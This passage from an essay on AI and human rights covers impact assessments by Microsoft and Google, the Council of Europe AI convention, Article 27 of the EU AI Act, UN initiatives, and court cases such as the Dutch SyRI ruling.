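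Latonero and Agarwal want companies to repeat the human rights impact assessment (HRIA) during design, deployment and use. An assessment before release can't predict every use of a system, and waiting until after a disaster is too late for the people who died. AI also changes more often than a mine does, because developers retrain models and replace their data. The Toda Peace Institute suggests a new HRIA at least every five years, or sooner if conditions worsen, but five years is far too long for a model that its developer updates every few months.

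Latonero also wants computer scientists and social scientists to work alongside human rights experts on impact assessment teams. Assessors need to be able to analyse a ranking algorithm before they can recommend changes to it. Engineers would have to keep records of their data and design decisions for the assessors to inspect.

One thing such a team could do is test a system on smaller groups within the population. Latonero and Agarwal cite research from 2018 on commercial software that guessed people's gender from photographs. It made more mistakes with women than with men and with darker skin than with lighter skin, and it did especially badly with darker-skinned women. An average can hide such differences completely. Suppose that an identity check wrongly rejects 40 out of 1,000 people in each of two ethnic groups, and that each group includes 100 children. In one group the software rejects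 36 adults and four children, and in the other 20 adults and 20 children. The error rate is 4 percent for both groups, but it is 4 percent for children in the first and 20 percent for children in the second. (These numbers are invented.)

All this would produce better information. But Facebook had a good deal of information about Myanmar by 2015 and did not act on it, so the quality of the assessment can't have been the only problem. Latonero and Agarwal partly accept this. They call for commitment from company leaders and laws that require due diligence, and they suggest that civil society groups conduct HRIAs when a company refuses. Outsiders can test what a system does, but they usually won't have access to its internal data.

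### Microsoft's work for US law enforcement

In June 2021 a Catholic order, the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, filed a shareholder resolution asking Microsoft for an independent assessment of its government contracts. One concern was the New York police's Domain Awareness System, which Microsoft helped develop and which combines cameras, licence plate readers and radiation sensors. Microsoft agreed to an assessment that October, and the order withdrew its resolution. The law firm Foley Hoag carried out the assessment and published the results in June 2023.

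Open MIC's *Microsoft’s 2023 HRIA Misses the Mark on Expectations for the Tech Sector* criticises the assessment in detail. Open MIC had helped write the resolution, so it was not neutral. It reports the assessors' conclusion that Microsoft could "at most" be directly linked to harms from its Azure cloud services, unless it was more involved in developing the products. The assessors compared cloud platforms and AI to building materials, and to paper that someone else uses to write a book.

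Open MIC objects that they ignored guidance from the B-Tech Project, in which the UN human rights office applies the Guiding Principles to technology companies. According to this guidance, a company can contribute to harm through how it designs, promotes or sells a product. Assessors should ask whether the company made the harm possible or encouraged it, and whether it failed to act on risks it knew or should have known about.

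The comparison with paper is reasonable for storage space that anyone can rent. It is much weaker when a company helps build a surveillance system for a particular police department, because the company then knows the customer and the purpose. But the B-Tech guidance doesn't prove that Microsoft contributed to any particular harm. Open MIC supports the assessors' recommendations and says only that they might have reached a different conclusion if they had applied the guidance.

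The introduction to Foley Hoag's *A Human Rights Impact Assessment of Microsoft's Enterprise Cloud and AI Technologies* calls Microsoft "a human rights leader among technology companies". Foley Hoag and BSR each worked for the company they assessed, and for the gravest harms each chose the category that requires the least of that company. Two cases can't establish a bias, but they are a good reason to want assessors the company doesn't select.

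### Google's approach in 2025

Other developers have made human rights part of their internal procedures. At a June 2025 conference session recorded in Digital Watch's *WS #362 Incorporating Human Rights in AI Risk Management* (2025), Alexandria Walden of Google said that the company's board reviews human rights risks and that its AI principles build on its commitment to the Guiding Principles. She said that staff who develop AI should consider which rights their work might affect, and that Google uses methods such as red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. She conceded that the company does not do all this perfectly.

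This is closer than a single HRIA to the continuous process that Latonero recommends, but it is harder to check. Latonero and Agarwal could compare BSR's published study with the UN's findings and point out what was missing, but outsiders can't do this with an internal review. Red teaming also finds bad outputs more easily than bad uses, such as a government using accurate software to track its critics.

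### Human rights as a standard for a model's own conduct

Latonero addresses his recommendations to institutions and does not propose human rights as rules for an AI model to follow. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, considers that idea in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as a standard for AI. Human rights are one candidate, since people from many traditions support them for different reasons. Gabriel also discusses the principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, and voting procedures that combine people's views.

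In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022), Bajgar and Horenovsky argue that negative rights have wide enough support for international regulation and are specific enough for engineers to turn into safety constraints. Negative rights require others to refrain from something, such as killing or torturing a person, while positive rights require someone to provide something, such as schooling. Their argument is most convincing for killing and torture. Privacy is harder because it has exceptions. If a user asks a model to identify the person behind an anonymous account that has been sending threats, the model has to weigh the user's safety against the other person's privacy, usually without being able to check the user's story.

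Anthropic took some of the principles in its first published constitution for its Claude models, in 2023, from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. During training, a model compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle. The January 2026 constitution relies more on Claude's judgment. It lists privacy, equal treatment and political freedom among many values to weigh, and adds a few absolute prohibitions, such as helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI calls human safety and human rights "paramount" to its mission and rules out using its models for genocide, torture, forced labour, persecution or mass surveillance.

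Each company wrote its own document and can revise it, and neither document gives people harmed by a model a right to a remedy. Training a model to respect privacy in its answers also doesn't settle whether the company should sell the model to a police force that jails journalists. The company's managers must make that decision, and an HRIA should inform it.

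## Governments, the United Nations and civil society

Latonero asks governments to acknowledge their human rights obligations, to write a duty to protect fundamental rights into national AI policies, guidelines and "possible regulations", and to argue at the UN for AI that respects human rights. These requests are modest, since a government could meet them all without passing a law. Five months earlier, Access Now and its partners had insisted in the Toronto Declaration that government measures be binding.

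Few governments had even mentioned human rights in their AI strategies. Van Veen and Cath cite a 2017 study in which Oxford Internet Institute researchers read AI strategies from the White House, the European Parliament and the UK House of Commons and found no references to the human rights framework. The strategies mostly treated bias, privacy and accountability as ethical issues.

Governments now commonly acknowledge that AI affects human rights. Access Now's *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance* describes two 2024 resolutions, one led by the United States and one by China, in which the UN General Assembly did so by consensus. Neither covers military AI. In July 2024 the US State Department published a risk management profile for AI and human rights. It applies the four functions of NIST's voluntary framework for AI risk (govern, map, measure and manage) to human rights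 harms such as discrimination and unlawful surveillance. The profile is close to the "guidelines" Latonero had in mind, but organisations can ignore it without penalty, and it is now in the department's archive of the Biden administration's website.

US policy on international cooperation has changed even more. At a summit in India in February 2026, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to The Star's *UN touts panel for 'human control' of AI at global summit* (2026).

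European governments have gone beyond what Latonero asked for by writing human rights into a treaty and a statute. There is no evidence that his report led to either.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU, that oversees the European Convention on Human Rights. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first binding treaty on AI and human rights. States that join it must assess the risks AI systems pose to human rights, follow principles such as transparency and equality, and provide remedies.

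The treaty opened for signature in September 2024 but is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, according to the website of Alain Berset, the organisation's secretary general. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and the United States, but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so the treaty still needs all three member-state ratifications. Even if four more signatories ratified it before the end of December 2026, it would not take effect until April 2027.

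The treaty's treatment of companies is a compromise. A state must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies working on their behalf. For other companies, as the European Commission (2025) explains, a state must address the risks but may choose between applying the treaty's obligations and taking "other appropriate measures". The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe had always wanted the treaty to cover companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the obligations to them, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine has chosen other measures. A Norwegian bank and a Ukrainian bank could therefore use the same credit software under quite different rules. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) warns that this lack of clarity makes the law less predictable, a serious risk because companies develop so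 much of AI.

The exemption for national security is a wider gap. States need not apply the treaty to AI that protects their security interests, and it does not cover national defence at all. SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who called the wording of the treaty's principles and obligations "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that it raises serious questions about whether anyone can enforce them effectively. States exempt security work on the understanding that it will still respect international law, including human rights law. An intelligence agency that uses AI to read people's messages therefore remains bound by the right to privacy under older treaties. But it need not meet the new duties specific to AI, such as assessing a system's risks, so its victims may never learn of the system they could complain about.

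### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires certain organisations to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. This assessment resembles the human rights impact assessment (HRIA) that Latonero recommended, but it is compulsory for those organisations.

Suppose that a city wants software to pick out benefit claims that may be fraudulent. It would have to describe:

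- how it will use the software, for how long and how often
- which groups of people the software is likely to affect, and how it could harm them
- how staff will oversee the software
- what the city will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain

The city would then send the results to the national regulator and update the assessment if any of these facts changed. Article 27 does not require the city to consult the claimants or get the regulator's approval.

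The duty under Article 27 falls on public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Latonero's three examples at the 2019 conference were credit decisions, jail sentences and job applications. Article 27 covers banks and courts, but a private employer that screens applicants with AI usually has no such duty, even though the Act classes recruitment software as high-risk. The company that builds the system doesn't have to carry out this assessment either. It has a separate duty to manage risks to fundamental rights, but Latonero wanted developers to do HRIAs throughout a system's life.

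The duty will not apply until 2 December 2027. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. EU legislators explained that technical standards and national regulators were not ready, and that compliance had proved more burdensome than expected. Armangau (2025) reported in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* that experts and members of the European Parliament regretted the delay when the Commission proposed it.

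If a system meant for public authorities was already on the market before the December 2027 deadline, its developers and users have until August 2030 to comply, unless its design changes significantly before then. A bank may never have to assess its credit software if the software was on the market before the 2027 deadline and its design stays much the same. This gives organisations a reason to buy systems early and change them little.

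The Omnibus also made the assessment easier. An organisation can now reuse parts of the data protection assessment that EU privacy law already requires, and the Commission's AI Office will provide a questionnaire. But a questionnaire also makes it easier to treat the assessment as a formality, and the Act leaves the penalty for skipping the assessment largely to national law.

### Whether the exemptions hollow out the laws

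Access Now argues that the AI Act and the convention are so full of exceptions that they "make a mockery" of governing AI through rights. It objects that the Act fails to ban the most dangerous uses of AI, discriminates against migrants, and exempts police and migration authorities from transparency requirements. It also points out that Israel signed the convention while using AI to select targets in Gaza. Israel has not ratified the convention, but ratification would make little difference to this use of AI because the convention excludes national defence.

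Binding duties now exist where in 2018 there were mostly principles. The AI Act has banned some practices since February 2025, including systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities and some kinds of social scoring. On 2 December 2026 it also became illegal in the EU to sell or use AI systems made to produce sexual images of real people without their consent. Legislators used the terms of the proportionality test to justify this ban, writing that it interferes with freedom of expression but protects the rights of others. They limited it to realistic images of identifiable people. They also gave the AI Office the power to inspect the premises of some AI companies and to fine them.

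This reply is convincing for app makers, and it will be for banks and welfare offices once Article 27 applies. It is much weaker for border guards, soldiers and intelligence agencies, who can do some of the worst things AI makes possible. Human rights law developed largely to restrain such officials, so Access Now is right to consider their exemptions important. "Mockery" is still too strong a word for a law that bans products and fines the companies that sell them. It fits the convention somewhat better, because the convention is not yet binding on anyone.

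### The United Nations

Latonero wants UN human rights investigators to continue researching and publicising the harms of AI, and they have. In 2019 Philip Alston, then the UN's independent expert on extreme poverty, reported to the General Assembly on governments that use automated systems to run welfare. In 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that seriously threaten human rights until adequate safeguards were in place, but governments did not adopt one.

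Latonero also asks UN officials and governments to evaluate whether the UN's existing mechanisms for monitoring and redress are adequate for AI. The mechanisms for redress seem inadequate. The UN committees that oversee human rights treaties can hear a person's complaint only against a state that has accepted the procedure, and they cannot enforce their findings. Neither the United States nor China accepts such complaints under any UN human rights treaty, so a person harmed by either government's AI systems cannot bring one to these committees.

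In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is meant to do for AI what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate policy. According to United Nations in India, its 40 experts are to replace "hype and fear" with shared evidence. The General Assembly also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all states can discuss the subject. UN Geneva's *AI Governance* (2026) records that the Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026. Neither body hears complaints or orders remedies, but the panel could help courts indirectly, since judges deciding whether a risk was foreseeable need evidence that both sides accept.

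Finally, Latonero asks UN leaders to take a central role in debates on technology by promoting values based on "fundamental rights and human dignity". António Guterres, the secretary-general, has taken that role. In September 2026 he called for guardrails "with human dignity at the centre", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). On 23 November, at the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, he urged states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

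The next day Guterres told the Security Council that accountability must reach the companies that build AI. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes him comparing AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, whose makers earned trust because governments held them to account. These examples come more from safety regulation than from human rights law. An aviation regulator tests an aircraft before anyone flies in it, while a human rights court usually judges a state after someone has been harmed. Testing in advance is probably the better model for the most powerful AI systems, because no court can remedy a catastrophe. But a framework designed for those systems may not help someone who loses a benefit because of a simple scoring program.

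The deadline looks hard to meet. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor will have to persuade the states, and the US government has already rejected the idea of global governance. Access Now has suggested that the UN take the narrower steps of defining which uses of AI are incompatible with human rights, starting with biometric mass surveillance and predictive policing, and requiring human rights due diligence when its own agencies buy AI. The UN could set its own purchasing rules without US consent to every detail.

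### Civil society

In his summary, Latonero makes no recommendation to civil society alone. He mentions local groups there mainly as people technology companies should consult about risks, but the Myanmar case shows that a company may do little in response to their warnings.

Van Veen and Cath gave these groups a more combative role. They wanted human rights organisations to litigate, protest, campaign and publish research, and so to "antagonize powerful actors". They named Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch as likely leaders but also saw a role for labour unions and small national groups. They thought UN bodies would not discuss AI enough unless activists pushed them to. They also thought people might see human rights as irrelevant if the human rights community joined the debate late.

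The Toronto Declaration was an attempt to turn this kind of pressure into specific demands. It has no legal force, but it is much more detailed than Latonero's summary. Some of its demands now have a counterpart in EU law, at least on paper:

| Demand in the Toronto Declaration | The EU AI Act, as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Public bodies assess a system before they buy it and regularly afterwards | Article 27 requires an assessment before first use, and updates when the facts change |
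| Affected groups have decision-making power in design and testing | No such duty |
| Public bodies disclose where they use machine learning | They must register high-risk systems in an EU database, but the public can't see the entries for police and migration |
| Public bodies don't use "black box" systems in high-risk contexts | No ban, but developers must make high-risk systems clear enough for users to interpret the results |
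| Independent auditors examine companies' riskiest systems | Developers can check most of the systems that Article 27 covers themselves |
| Remedies are in place before a system goes into use | People can complain to a regulator, but the Act gives them no right to compensation |

The declaration also says that a company should not deploy a system if the risk of discrimination is too high or impossible to reduce. This may be its most important sentence for companies, since an assessment does little for the people at risk if it can never lead a company to decide against deployment.

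### Human rights in court

The main practical argument for basing AI governance on human rights rather than ethics is that courts can enforce human rights. The South Wales Police case is one example, and a Dutch case from the same year is a stronger one because the judges set aside legislation.

System Risk Indication (SyRI) was a Dutch government program for detecting welfare and tax fraud. Several agencies could pool up to 17 categories of data about an area's residents, including work, debts, housing and benefits. The software compared the data with a risk model and flagged people for investigation. The authorities had used it only in poorer districts. A coalition of civil liberties groups and two writers sued the state, and the country's largest trade union federation joined them. Alston sent the court a brief supporting their case. Van Veen, one of Alston's advisers, had called for this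 kind of litigation less than two years earlier.

On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but held that the law did not strike a fair balance between that aim and privacy. The government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, so residents couldn't find out why the software had flagged them, and the court couldn't check whether it discriminated against poor people or immigrants. The judges declared that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect. The government did not appeal and stopped using the system.

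Neither an ethics code nor the Dutch constitution could have done this. Dutch judges may not review acts of parliament against the constitution, but they must not apply laws that conflict with treaties. The human rights treaty was therefore the claimants' strongest legal basis for challenging a statute that parliament had properly passed.

The ruling was narrow, though, because the judges did not forbid the government to combine data to look for fraud. A more open system might be lawful. The judges could rule only because somebody had sued. In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million, partly for using people's nationality to select childcare benefit claims for checks. By then the administration had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud.

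Enforcement also depends heavily on the country. When the United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, the Senate declared that the treaty's main articles could not be enforced in American courts without further legislation. An American with the same complaint as the Dutch residents would have to rely on the US Constitution or a statute.

Even a clear win in an international court may achieve little if the government refuses to comply. In 2019 the Moscow police used facial recognition to find Nikolay Glukhin, who had travelled on the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. A Russian court fined him for failing to notify the authorities of his demonstration. In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and freedom of expression, and ordered it to pay him €9,800 in damages.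 Russia had left the European Convention the year before, and had already passed a law against enforcing the court's new judgments.
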